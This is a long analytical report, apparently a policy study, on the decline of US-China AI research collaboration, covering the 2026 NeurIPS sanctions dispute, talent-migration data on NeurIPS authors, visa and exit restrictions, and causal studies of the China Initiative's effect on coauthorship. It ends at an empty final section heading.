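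Recognition of researchers in mainland China has lagged behind their authorship. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is the first person to give an invited talk at the main NeurIPS venue while working at a university or research institute in mainland China, and even he spent more than 20 years at Microsoft Research. Lidong Zhou gave an invited talk in 2024, but he was then head of Microsoft's laboratory in Asia.

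The 2026 awards are similar. 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) lists four best papers in the main track, none affiliated with a Chinese institution. But one runner-up is a joint paper by researchers at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California. It proves that a model can still predict reliably when it compresses its data imperfectly, as long as the error stays within a fixed amount. A few prizes are weak evidence about thousands of papers, and a year earlier a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers.

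### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

On 23 March 2026, the foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's conference with a new clause on US sanctions. As Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) explains, the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a US government database of such organisations.

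The database was very broad. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) lists Huawei, the drone maker DJI, the chipmaker SMIC and two major universities, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, among the Chinese organisations that US agencies have sanctioned. According to The Wire China, the clause implied a ban on these organisations' collaborators as well. An American who had written a paper with someone at Beihang might therefore have been unable to submit it.

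Chinese organisations responded within days. On 25 March, the CCF called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. The CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not promptly correct the mistake, according to the statement reproduced in Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call. According to Caixin, two Tencent researchers declined senior roles at the conference, and Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review for the first time since 2020.

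The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, also condemned NeurIPS on 26 March. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes CAST's accusation that NeurIPS had introduced "political hegemony into academic exchanges". CAST added that no obstacle would shake China's confidence in achieving self-reliance in science and technology.

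In its *Statement* (2026), the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for grants to attend NeurIPS 2026. It redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also said that researchers applying for CAST-funded projects could no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements.

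NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day, 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, explaining that the link led to a tool covering far more restrictions than the conference legally had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. It replaced the link and said its policy now matched those of other international conferences and its own past practice.

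The correction narrowed the restriction but did not remove it. Organisers said the rules applied only to those on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which The Wire China describes as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. Press accounts are unclear about how many Chinese organisations are still restricted. Tang reports that about 873 Chinese entities are on the Treasury list, but also writes that the original clause used this list. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, describes the original clause as an expansion of earlier restrictions, which fits the explanation NeurIPS gave. By November the handbook's eligibility section had shrunk to one line referring authors to US State Department guidelines.

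CAST kept its penalties after the apology, though they are milder than some reports suggested. The Star wrote that CAST would no longer recognise papers accepted by NeurIPS that year, but the statement applies this only to applications for CAST's own projects. China's national scientific societies may still evaluate the papers, and CAST says it will accept their judgement of a paper's academic influence. The CCF does not seem to have carried out its threat. *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University page listing the federation's recommended conferences and their 2026 deadlines, still has NeurIPS in the top grade, but the page could be out of date.

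### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

As NeurIPS 2026 opened, nobody appeared to have published figures for Chinese submissions, acceptances or attendance. Reports from the spring suggest some loss of Chinese participation. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior reviewing role, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that others in China would see a NeurIPS paper as "politically incorrect", which would harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his collaborators came from different regions and institutions and faced different constraints. These accounts predate the May deadline, and some researchers may have changed their minds.

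The closest available comparison is IJCAI, which met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. The CCF had downgraded it from A to B, which should have made it less attractive to Chinese authors. They still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. Leiphone concludes that CCF grades may influence Chinese researchers less than people assume. That is plausible, but many authors had probably started their papers before hearing of the downgrade. A lower grade is also a much milder signal than a public call for a boycott in the name of national dignity.

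Publication and attendance also diverged at IJCAI. Chinese authors wrote over 60% of the submissions, but only 26% of registrants, or 669, were from China. The reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls than that, which Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed largely to visa refusals. A count of the 541 accepted Chinese papers would therefore overstate the Chinese presence in Bremen and how much Chinese and foreign researchers talked to each other there.

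### Chinese alternatives

CAST's redirected grants give Chinese conferences some extra money, although CAST did not specify the amount in its statement. Citing an unnamed scientist involved in one such conference, The Wire China reported that CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of domestic AI conferences in the weeks after the dispute to discuss how to make them more competitive. There is little public evidence of what came of the talks.

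A rival to NeurIPS would be slow to build, because researchers submit to the conferences that other good researchers read and attend, and a new one has to attract many of them at once. Chinese bodies can speed this up by changing what counts towards jobs and grants. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, argued after the dispute for a more equal system of academic evaluation, and wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If a strong Chinese conference did not attract foreign researchers, each country would have its own reviewers and its own standards for a good evaluation.

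International conferences could move closer to China. ICML met in Seoul in 2026, NeurIPS chose Sydney as its main site, and IJCAI will go to Kyoto in August 2027. Bo An said that IJCAI's organisers were considering changes to the programme to increase Chinese participation. But moving a conference does not change which country's law its organisers must obey. NeurIPS was already due to meet in Australia when its American foundation published the sanctions clause.

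### Mutual dependence or separation

The quick reversal could mean that the two research communities need each other too much to separate. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a commentary that appeared the day after the apology, argues that China had leverage. Chinese institutions had become the conference's largest source of papers, and a conference with more than 21,000 submissions needs many reviewers. There was also a precedent in 2019, when IEEE, a large engineering society and publisher, lifted a ban affecting Huawei researchers after strong opposition from Chinese academics.

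But NeurIPS gave up very little by reversing the broader ban. It said the law had never required that ban, so the protests may only have hurried the correction of a mistake. The real test of authors' leverage would come if US law did require NeurIPS to exclude a large group of Chinese researchers. However many authors threatened to leave, the foundation could then give way only by moving abroad, which some researchers proposed, according to The Transmitter. The Transmitter also noted that, even after the apology, the handbook said the foundation had to comply with US sanctions and trade restrictions.

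Dependence and separation can also go together, since a country that discovers it depends on a foreign institution has a good reason to build its own. China's response followed this pattern. CAST moved money towards Chinese conferences but left researchers a way to get credit for their NeurIPS papers, as one might expect from an organisation that wants independence but still depends on foreign conferences.

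Attendance is likely to suffer more lasting damage than publication. CAST's penalties left Chinese researchers free to submit papers, and Americans can read those papers wherever the authors present them. The lost travel grants are harder to replace, because they paid for trips to conferences, where researchers pick up testing skills and learn what their peers expect of them by talking to each other.

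## Career records: where AI researchers train, move and stay

People who study or work abroad spend years with foreign colleagues, compared with about a week for conference visitors. These longer stays matter to US-China collaboration because most joint papers across the sciences have included an author who had moved between the two countries.

Talent studies track AI researchers' moves by taking researchers with papers at one selective conference and looking up where each took a first degree, went to graduate school and works now. They use the first degree as a rough substitute for country of origin, since few researchers publish their nationality, so someone who grew up in Shanghai and took a first degree in Toronto counts as Canadian.

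MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, ran the first two studies on authors from NeurIPS 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) explains that the conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions, so its authors are a fair proxy for the top fifth of the field. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China continued the series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026).

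NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of these authors. They used the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the conference's submission platform (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI coding tools helped process the data, and people checked the results.

The table compares the three studies. The 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the 38% in the last row comes from KrASIA. The table gives both figures where sources disagree about 2022. "Chinese-trained" means having a first degree from a university in China.

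| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-trained | 29% | 46% or 47% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% or 28% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% or 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| US-based authors who are Chinese-trained | 27% | 38% | about 42% |

More of these researchers now work in China than in the US, and more of those trained in China now work there. But Chinese-trained researchers also make up a growing share of those in the US, because the Chinese-trained group has grown so quickly. By the table's figures, about 14% of the 2025 sample (42% of 34%) were Chinese-trained researchers working in the US. That is a quarter of all Chinese-trained researchers, down from 56% in 2019.

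The number of Chinese-trained researchers in the US has probably risen, since NeurIPS accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. American researchers are therefore at least as likely as before to have a Chinese-trained colleague, but Chinese-trained researchers are much less likely than before to have American colleagues.

### Whether the 2025 figures can be compared with 2022

The uncertainty in the comparison comes mostly from the 2022 sample, which the Carnegie Endowment describes only as random and much smaller than the later one. If it was about as large as the 2019 sample of 675 people, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the share working in China and about 5 for the share of Chinese-trained researchers who stayed there. Chance cannot plausibly explain the rises of 14 and 12 points in these shares.

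The finding about US-based researchers is less certain, because the figure has risen only four points since 2022 and the 2022 figure would have a margin of error of about five points. The rise since 2019, from 27% to about 42%, is much too large to be chance.

Ma and Yang also report 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the US for every American-trained one in China, down from 46 in 2022. A sample of 675 would have included only two or three American-trained researchers in China, so one more or one fewer would have changed the 2022 ratio a great deal.

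Selection bias is a bigger concern than sample size. The 2025 sample appears to consist of authors with full career histories on OpenReview, and researchers in one country may fill in their profiles more often than those in another. But the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole trend. For China's true share to have stayed at 27%, only about 18% of the untraced authors could work there, compared with 41% of the traced ones.

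A separate analysis by The Economist, described in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, found that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. This is below Carnegie's 57%, which could mean Carnegie's sample leans towards Chinese-trained researchers, but the trend is the same.

Changes in who submits to NeurIPS could also affect the figures. If graduates who stay in China start sending more papers to the conference, the measured share who stay would rise even if the same proportion of Chinese graduates moved to the US every year. Chinese universities have become the conference's largest source of papers, so this probably accounts for some of the increase.

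The study reports a net "brain gain" of 2,145 researchers for the US in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures cover moves over whole careers, not just those made in 2025, since they closely match the difference between how many people in the sample took a first degree in each country and how many work there now.

### Fewer arrivals or more departures

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time, which avoided the problem of a changing conference. The 2019 sample included 100 Chinese-trained researchers at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Historically, around 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the US for a doctorate stayed long term, so 87 is about normal for a group this small.

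The US has therefore kept most of the Chinese researchers it had, but seems to attract a smaller share of new ones. This will affect joint papers slowly, because people who move often keep writing with colleagues back home for a decade or more. A student who chose Tsinghua over Stanford in 2022 might otherwise have written joint papers well into the 2030s.

Some of the decline in movement is not specific to the US and China. MacroPolo found that 42% of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Almost all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample were working in India. The pandemic and growing domestic AI industries probably kept many researchers where they were.

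Conference authors may not be the people who decide how a company tests and releases its models, so it helps to look separately at the staff of leading developers. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced 356 researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers. More than half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the US had returned home, but this was almost inevitable because the study sampled only people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. The study shows how little foreign experience the company needed, but it is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers return from the US.

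凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) reports The Economist's finding that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. According to a leaked list the article also mentions, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

### Migration and the impact of joint papers

AlShebli and colleagues measured migration using the addresses on papers published between 2000 and 2021. They counted people as AI scientists if they had written at least three papers, mostly about AI, and as movers if they published from one country and later from another. Someone who left Beijing for an American doctorate before publishing anything does not count as a mover. The study therefore misses many of the students that talent studies include, and is more informative about established researchers.

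China and the US were each other's largest source of incoming AI scientists, and both flows grew over the period. The scientists who moved to China were on average more experienced, more productive and more often cited than those who moved to the US. This could matter for safety because a senior returnee who runs a laboratory can decide how its members test models, while a new postdoctoral researcher usually cannot.

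Judging by their names, 98.8% of researchers who moved from China to the US and 96.0% of those who moved the other way had Asian ancestry. If fear of investigation discourages Chinese-born scientists from keeping up foreign contacts, very few other people could take their place.

The same study compared citations for papers published in the same year, by teams of the same size, whose last authors worked at the same institution. Throughout the period, papers led from China received more citations within two years if they had a US-based coauthor. For papers led from the US, having a Chinese coauthor made no difference in the first decade but was associated with significantly more citations in the last five years.

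One objection is that researchers choose their collaborators. A professor at Tsinghua might invite an American partner only for her most promising project, and well-known Americans might join only projects that look promising. The joint paper would then do better even if the partner contributed nothing. Matching on institution does not solve this, because projects within one university vary widely in quality.

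AlShebli and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared papers with the same last author, which rules out the explanation that better laboratory heads collaborate more. It also remained when they left out citations from the paper's own country. The authors' fame is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since joint papers also do better at leading conferences, where review is anonymous. But none of these tests can show whether professors save their best ideas for joint projects.

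Other pairs of countries have this advantage too. Papers that Chinese researchers wrote with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, the UK or Canada had more impact than those they wrote with Americans. For US researchers, partnerships with China had the most impact.

If selection explains most of the citation advantage, researchers who lose a foreign partner may still write equally good papers and find nearly as many readers. They will have fewer readers if the partnership itself improves the work or brings it a second audience. Citations are weak evidence of how a laboratory handles risk, however, and these data end in 2021.

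### US limits on entry

In 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, the US suspended the entry of certain students and researchers from China. In November 2026, Ma was still urging the government in a Washington Post article to revoke the order, according to 凤凰网, so it was presumably still in force. The Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners.

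Other obstacles are less formal. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas from 2018 onwards, which left some Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Daily flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025.

The effect of the visa rules on AI research is unclear. The Carnegie Endowment lists the rules as one of two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay at home. The other is that jobs in China's AI industry have become easier to find. Its data show where people work, but not whether they failed to get a visa or never wanted one. Surveys of Chinese students who had offers from American universities would help distinguish the two groups.

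### Chinese limits on leaving

China's published rules are narrower than the restrictions journalists have reported. A State Council regulation, Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), the regulation lets the authorities bar from leaving any citizen who has broken the rules on exporting or importing technology and endangered industrial or technological security. Anyone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after returning.

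*841 号令深度解读*, by the lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026), notes that the regulation adds no general requirement for exit approval, so it does not require AI researchers to ask permission before a trip. Still, a researcher could reasonably worry that a technical conversation abroad might count as an illegal export of technology.

Reports of the stricter limits rely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that people doing "advanced AI work" at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Nusca (2026) notes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that China had long held the passports of some academics and managers of state-owned companies, but that restricting travel by staff at private AI companies was new. It was unclear whether the rule depended on a person's seniority or role.

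In September, Bloomberg reported that some spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. According to *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026), Bloomberg said the requirement was not a complete ban, and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of all restricted staff. The authorities reportedly planned to add more people over time.

These reports are plausible because the restrictions they describe would extend an older practice. Officials can give such instructions privately, so the lack of a published rule is only weak evidence against the reports. But nobody outside the Chinese government can say how many researchers need approval or how often officials refuse it. The reported restrictions began too late to explain why so many of the NeurIPS 2025 authors were working in China.

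If the reports are accurate, the restrictions apply to the people whose travel could matter most for safety. An engineer who tests DeepSeek's models before release has more to learn from a counterpart at an American company, and more to teach them, than a typical conference author does. Officials might approve a trip to a formal meeting on AI safety but refuse one to visit a former supervisor in California.

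### What people carry when they move

Researchers who move bring tacit knowledge (skill that is hard to write down) and a good sense of which published results to trust. They have also seen which precautions their former colleagues took when a deadline was close, not just the ones described in their papers, and they know whom to call when a test gives a strange result.

Yang Zhilin earned his first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author on widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. He founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models. His career is strong evidence that people take technical skill and contacts with them when they move, but it provides little evidence about safety norms. AI companies only began to publish policies on testing for dangerous abilities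 in 2023, so anyone who left the US before then could not have learned that practice there.

People who stay abroad can also link two research communities. A Chinese-born scientist in California can read a Chinese safety report that her American colleagues would miss, tell them whether to take it seriously, and ask a former classmate in Beijing how the authors ran their tests. None of this requires a joint paper, so it can continue even if joint work becomes risky and she stops writing with colleagues in China.

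This kind of contact is harder to keep up inside a company. Many of the 87 researchers who stayed in the US moved from universities to the private sector, and 41 now work for American companies. They may know more than any professor about how developers test their most capable models, but employers usually treat the details as confidential, and a friend at a Chinese competitor is one of the last people they could discuss them with.

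## Natural experiments and surveys: why the ties weakened

Across all sciences, the number of papers that American and Chinese researchers wrote together peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 by 2022, according to US National Science Foundation figures cited by the Quincy Institute. Several changes may have contributed. The most obvious is political, since the US government began investigating scientists with Chinese ties in 2018. Chinese researchers also had many more potential partners at home by 2022, and the pandemic stopped most travel for part of the period.

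### Restrictions since 2018

The pressure on American universities began in August 2018, when Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked them to investigate foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) report that the cases disclosed by July 2021 involved at least 214 scientists, and that 90% concerned resources or activities in China. Some of the scientists lost their funding or jobs.

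In November 2018, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative. Its stated purpose was to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed Chinese posts or income when they applied for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. One was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. His laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. In *The China Initiative must end* (2022), Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that the programme had found very little evidence of stolen trade secrets. The department ended it in early 2022, but funding agencies went on investigating researchers.

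Later US measures affected AI more directly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the export controls on advanced chips that the US introduced in October 2022 and tightened in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

In 2024, a House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party began to single out US-China coauthorship as a security threat. That December, the two governments renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement on stricter terms. According to the Quincy Institute, these include a requirement of reciprocity, closer oversight of data and a binding way to settle disputes. *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Congress was discussing a ban on using federal research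 funds to work with certain Chinese entities.

China has added obstacles of its own. Its Data Security Law of 2021 lets the authorities restrict which data leave the country, and a revised counter-espionage law of July 2023 broadened the definition of spying. According to a Quincy Institute brief, the Five-Year Plan for 2016–2020 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation and the next two plans had none, though this does not necessarily mean that cooperation is no longer important to Beijing. The limits on travel by AI staff came in 2026.

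### How a difference-in-differences comparison works

The coincidence in timing is weak evidence that the investigations caused the fall in joint papers, because so much else changed around 2018. A difference-in-differences comparison tries to isolate the effect of a policy by following two groups of researchers: a treated group, which the policy affected, and a control group, which it should have left alone. With T and C standing for the two groups' average results, the estimated effect is:

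(T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

Anything that changed equally for both groups cancels out.

Jia and colleagues' raw figures show why a control group is necessary. American life scientists who had worked with people in China received an average of 384 citations for the papers they published in each year from 2015 to 2018, but only 147 for each year from 2019 to 2021. This 62% fall was mostly because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. In the control group, scientists whose foreign partners were all in other countries, citations fell by a similar 58%, from 114 to 48. On a logarithmic scale, the two falls are 0.96 and 0.87. The difference of 0.09 means that the scientists with Chinese partners received about 9% fewer citations than if their citations had fallen at the same rate as the control group's.

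This method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the policy. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the groups moved together before the policy. The estimate can still be wrong if another event affected only the treated group at about the same time. If the policy also frightened people in the control group, the estimate will be too small.

### US scientists with Chinese partners

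Jia and colleagues' treated group was 35,140 life scientists in the US who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The control group was 78,086 scientists who had written with foreign partners in those years but with nobody in China up to 2018. After adjustment for earlier productivity and Asian heritage, the treated scientists' output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the control group, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%.

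The evidence that the investigations caused this is fairly good. The two groups had moved in parallel before 2019, and the gap opened that year, before the pandemic. The losses were larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and in fields with more US-China papers. The fall in citations is harder to interpret, because other scientists may have become less willing to cite people with Chinese ties even if their work was as good as before.

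Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. Others could legally have kept working with Chinese partners, but feared that any mistake in their paperwork would bring intense scrutiny. Several had changed their research direction.

These results probably apply only partly to machine learning. Some of the scientists interviewed had relied on laboratories and equipment in China, whereas a machine learning researcher who loses a Chinese partner can often continue with public code and rented computers. NIH also has much less influence over computer scientists than over biologists. However, the fear of making a paperwork mistake could affect anyone with a federal grant.

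*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is closer to machine learning because it covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics as a whole. The study matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 who had collaborated only with colleagues in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese coauthors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the control group. They also moved further from their usual topics, as measured by the journals they cited.

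By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese coauthors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The exits were concentrated in engineering and computing and in mathematics and the physical sciences. This is the most direct sign in these studies that the pressure reached fields near AI. But Li, Ma and colleagues define an exit as three years without a publication, which would include a computer scientist who joined a company for the salary and stopped publishing. Such moves explain the gap only if scientists with Chinese coauthors were more likely to make them.

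The tension seems to have had effects before the government opened any investigations. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, date the start of the pressure to 2016, when Donald Trump campaigned for president on hostility to China. They used online CVs to compare ethnically Chinese students with others, and found that the ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter US doctoral programmes. These students also became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, which suggests that better universities in China were not the whole explanation. The pattern also held for ethnically Chinese students who were not from China.

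A later revision of *Building a Wall Around Science* estimates the productivity loss among ethnically Chinese researchers in the US at 8–11%, up from 2–6% in the 2024 version. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than its size.

### Chinese researchers with American partners

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares two groups of researchers in China. The treated group was 23,662 researchers who had depended heavily on American coauthors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones. The control group was 17,858 researchers who had depended heavily on European coauthors and had no American ones. The sample spans 16 fields, including computer science.

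After 2018 the researchers with American ties published only about 1% fewer papers relative to the control group, but citations to their work fell by 6% and their publications in leading journals fell by 9%. They found as many new coauthors as before, mostly by replacing Americans with people elsewhere, but their coauthors now had weaker publication records on average.

The decline was mostly in new partnerships. The chance that one of these researchers published with a new or recent American coauthor in a given year fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 24.5%. The chance of publishing with an American coauthor of more than five years rose by 1.5 points. Researchers seem to have kept working with colleagues they already trusted and become more reluctant to start working with strangers.

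The results for computer science are less certain than the averages. The largest losses were in materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering. Aghion and colleagues also measure quality partly by publication in top journals, which is a poor measure for computer science because its best work appears at conferences. But they found larger losses in fields that American researchers dominated. Machine learning was such a field in the 2010s, so a Chinese researcher who lost an American partner then may have had trouble finding an equally good one elsewhere.

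### What scientists of Chinese origin reported

Because publication records do not show why scientists avoid collaborations, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the US. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of that group, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form and 66% worried that Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

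In a survey by Xie and colleagues, engineers and computer scientists were more likely than other respondents to want to avoid federal grants. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how afraid respondents were, which suggests that fear was the reason. The survey therefore supports the view that the chilling effect extends to machine learning, although the strongest causal study covers only the life sciences.

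The percentages are probably too high. Xie and colleagues could not draw a random sample, and they warn that self-selection and respondents' wish to give socially approved answers would both exaggerate the harm. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an organisation formed in response to Chen's arrest, and people with a grievance were presumably keener to take part.

Researchers who consider leaving also do not necessarily leave. Xie and colleagues found that the number of researchers returning to China had risen steadily before 2018 and rose faster afterwards, but remained very small compared with the number who stayed. Those who left included Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who directed a vision and robotics centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now leads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The great majority of Chinese-trained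 NeurIPS authors working in the US in 2019 were still there six years later.

Aghion and colleagues describe another survey, by Lee and Li in 2021. It found that 16% of scientists at leading US universities who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration earlier than planned. The most common reason, which 61% gave, was a wish to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative. According to Flynn and colleagues, the survey also found that 51% of ethnically Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with only 12% of scientists who were not Chinese.

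### Growth in Chinese capacity

In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) offers a rival explanation. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Chinese papers with a foreign coauthor fell in all 20 fields that she could analyse. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields with military uses, such as computer science, engineering and physics, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If security policy were driving the decline, one would expect the share to have fallen most in the sensitive fields.

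Wagner attributes much of the decline to the growth of research within China. Papers with only Chinese addresses rose from about 464,000 in 2018 to 1.08 million in 2025. Subtracting these from her totals shows that papers with a foreign coauthor grew more slowly, from about 140,000 to 230,000.

Patents also show that Chinese inventors depend less on American science than they used to. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to scientific papers that contained the same technical phrases. The share of links to Chinese papers rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the share to American papers fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the US overall in 2021 and was ahead in AI by 2025. Among phrases less than ten years old, 46% had first appeared in Chinese papers and 12% in American ones. A shared phrase does not prove that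 an inventor read the paper, but the shift is large, and it also appears in a smaller set of Chinese patents whose inventors filed in the US too.

Gallo and colleagues found that the long-run drift in AI began in the 2000s, well before the investigations. Growth in capacity fits that drift, but it explains the events after 2017 much less well.

Wagner counts all foreign partners together, which can hide a loss of American ones. Aghion and colleagues count the US and Europe separately, by the proportion of authors on each paper. Americans' share of Chinese papers fell from 3.5% in 2017 to 2.4% in 2021, while Europeans' share stayed at 2.4%. If growth in China's domestic research had diluted both shares equally, the European share would have dropped to about 1.6%. Some Chinese researchers may have replaced American partners with European ones, which would widen the gap between the two trends,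 but those switches would still need an explanation specific to the US.

The number of US-China papers also fell, by nearly a fifth, which faster growth elsewhere cannot explain by arithmetic alone. In Wagner's figures, international collaboration as a whole increased. This counts against the explanation that Chinese researchers switched to partners at home whom they could not have found a decade earlier, because such a switch should have reduced their work with other countries too. US papers with the European Union grew by 21% between 2017 and 2024, according to the Quincy Institute.

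Wagner's comparison of fields is also a weaker test than it looks, because US pressure extended to fields without military uses. The NIH investigations targeted the life sciences, and NIH funds much American research in neuroscience and psychology, two of the fields where the Chinese international share fell steeply. Wagner says that her data cannot separate the effect of policy from that of domestic growth, and that they do not capture collaborations that never began.

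The Quincy Institute reports that joint US-China papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54% over a decade. Joint papers on topic modelling, an older way of sorting documents by subject, fell by 51%, though few people would regard it as a security risk. Researchers in both countries had largely moved on to newer methods. Some of the fall in the neural network category could have the same cause, so it is not strong evidence of targeted pressure.

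Wagner also looked for signs that computer scientists had changed their wording to avoid attention. In a sample of abstracts, terms such as "jamming" and "surveillance" became rarer in papers with a Chinese address but more common worldwide. However, security-related terms overall increased more in the Chinese papers than in the global sample, because words like "drone" and "adversarial" rose sharply. The sample was small and the analysis preliminary, so the evidence that researchers disguised their work is weak.

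The most plausible reading is that growing capacity explains most of the slow relative decline, and political pressure much of the sharper break with the US after 2017. ASPI, in The Strategist, goes further and attributes the fall in joint work on critical technologies since 2019 to research-security policy. But its main evidence is the timing, and the studies with control groups support a more modest conclusion. They estimate losses for researchers who already had foreign partners, and nobody has made such a comparison for machine learning alone.

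### The pandemic and the move into companies

The pandemic worsened the decline but did not start it. Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* reports that the American share of Chinese papers was already shrinking, and that the number of Chinese papers with foreign coauthors first fell in 2022. Aghion and colleagues' design accounts for the pandemic particularly well, because China's closed borders also cut off researchers who worked with Europeans. In the American studies, the pandemic is harder to rule out as a cause of the later losses, because only the treated scientists depended on partners in China.

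US-China coauthorship in machine learning may also have declined because much of the most advanced work has moved from universities into companies, a shift most sciences haven't seen. Companies have commercial reasons to keep results to themselves and little reason to write papers with a foreign competitor. A professor who used to publish with a former student in Beijing may stop when she joins an American AI developer, even if no government discourages her. This could explain a good part of the decline in AI coauthorship, but no study appears to have measured how much.

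Companies still share some of their work. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek release the weights of many models, which are the learned numbers needed to run them. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers used Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. They also found that after the chip controls of 2022, Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models. If American researchers with plentiful chips were less interested in those methods, the controls could have reduced joint work by leading researchers in the two countries to study different problems.

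### Why the cause matters

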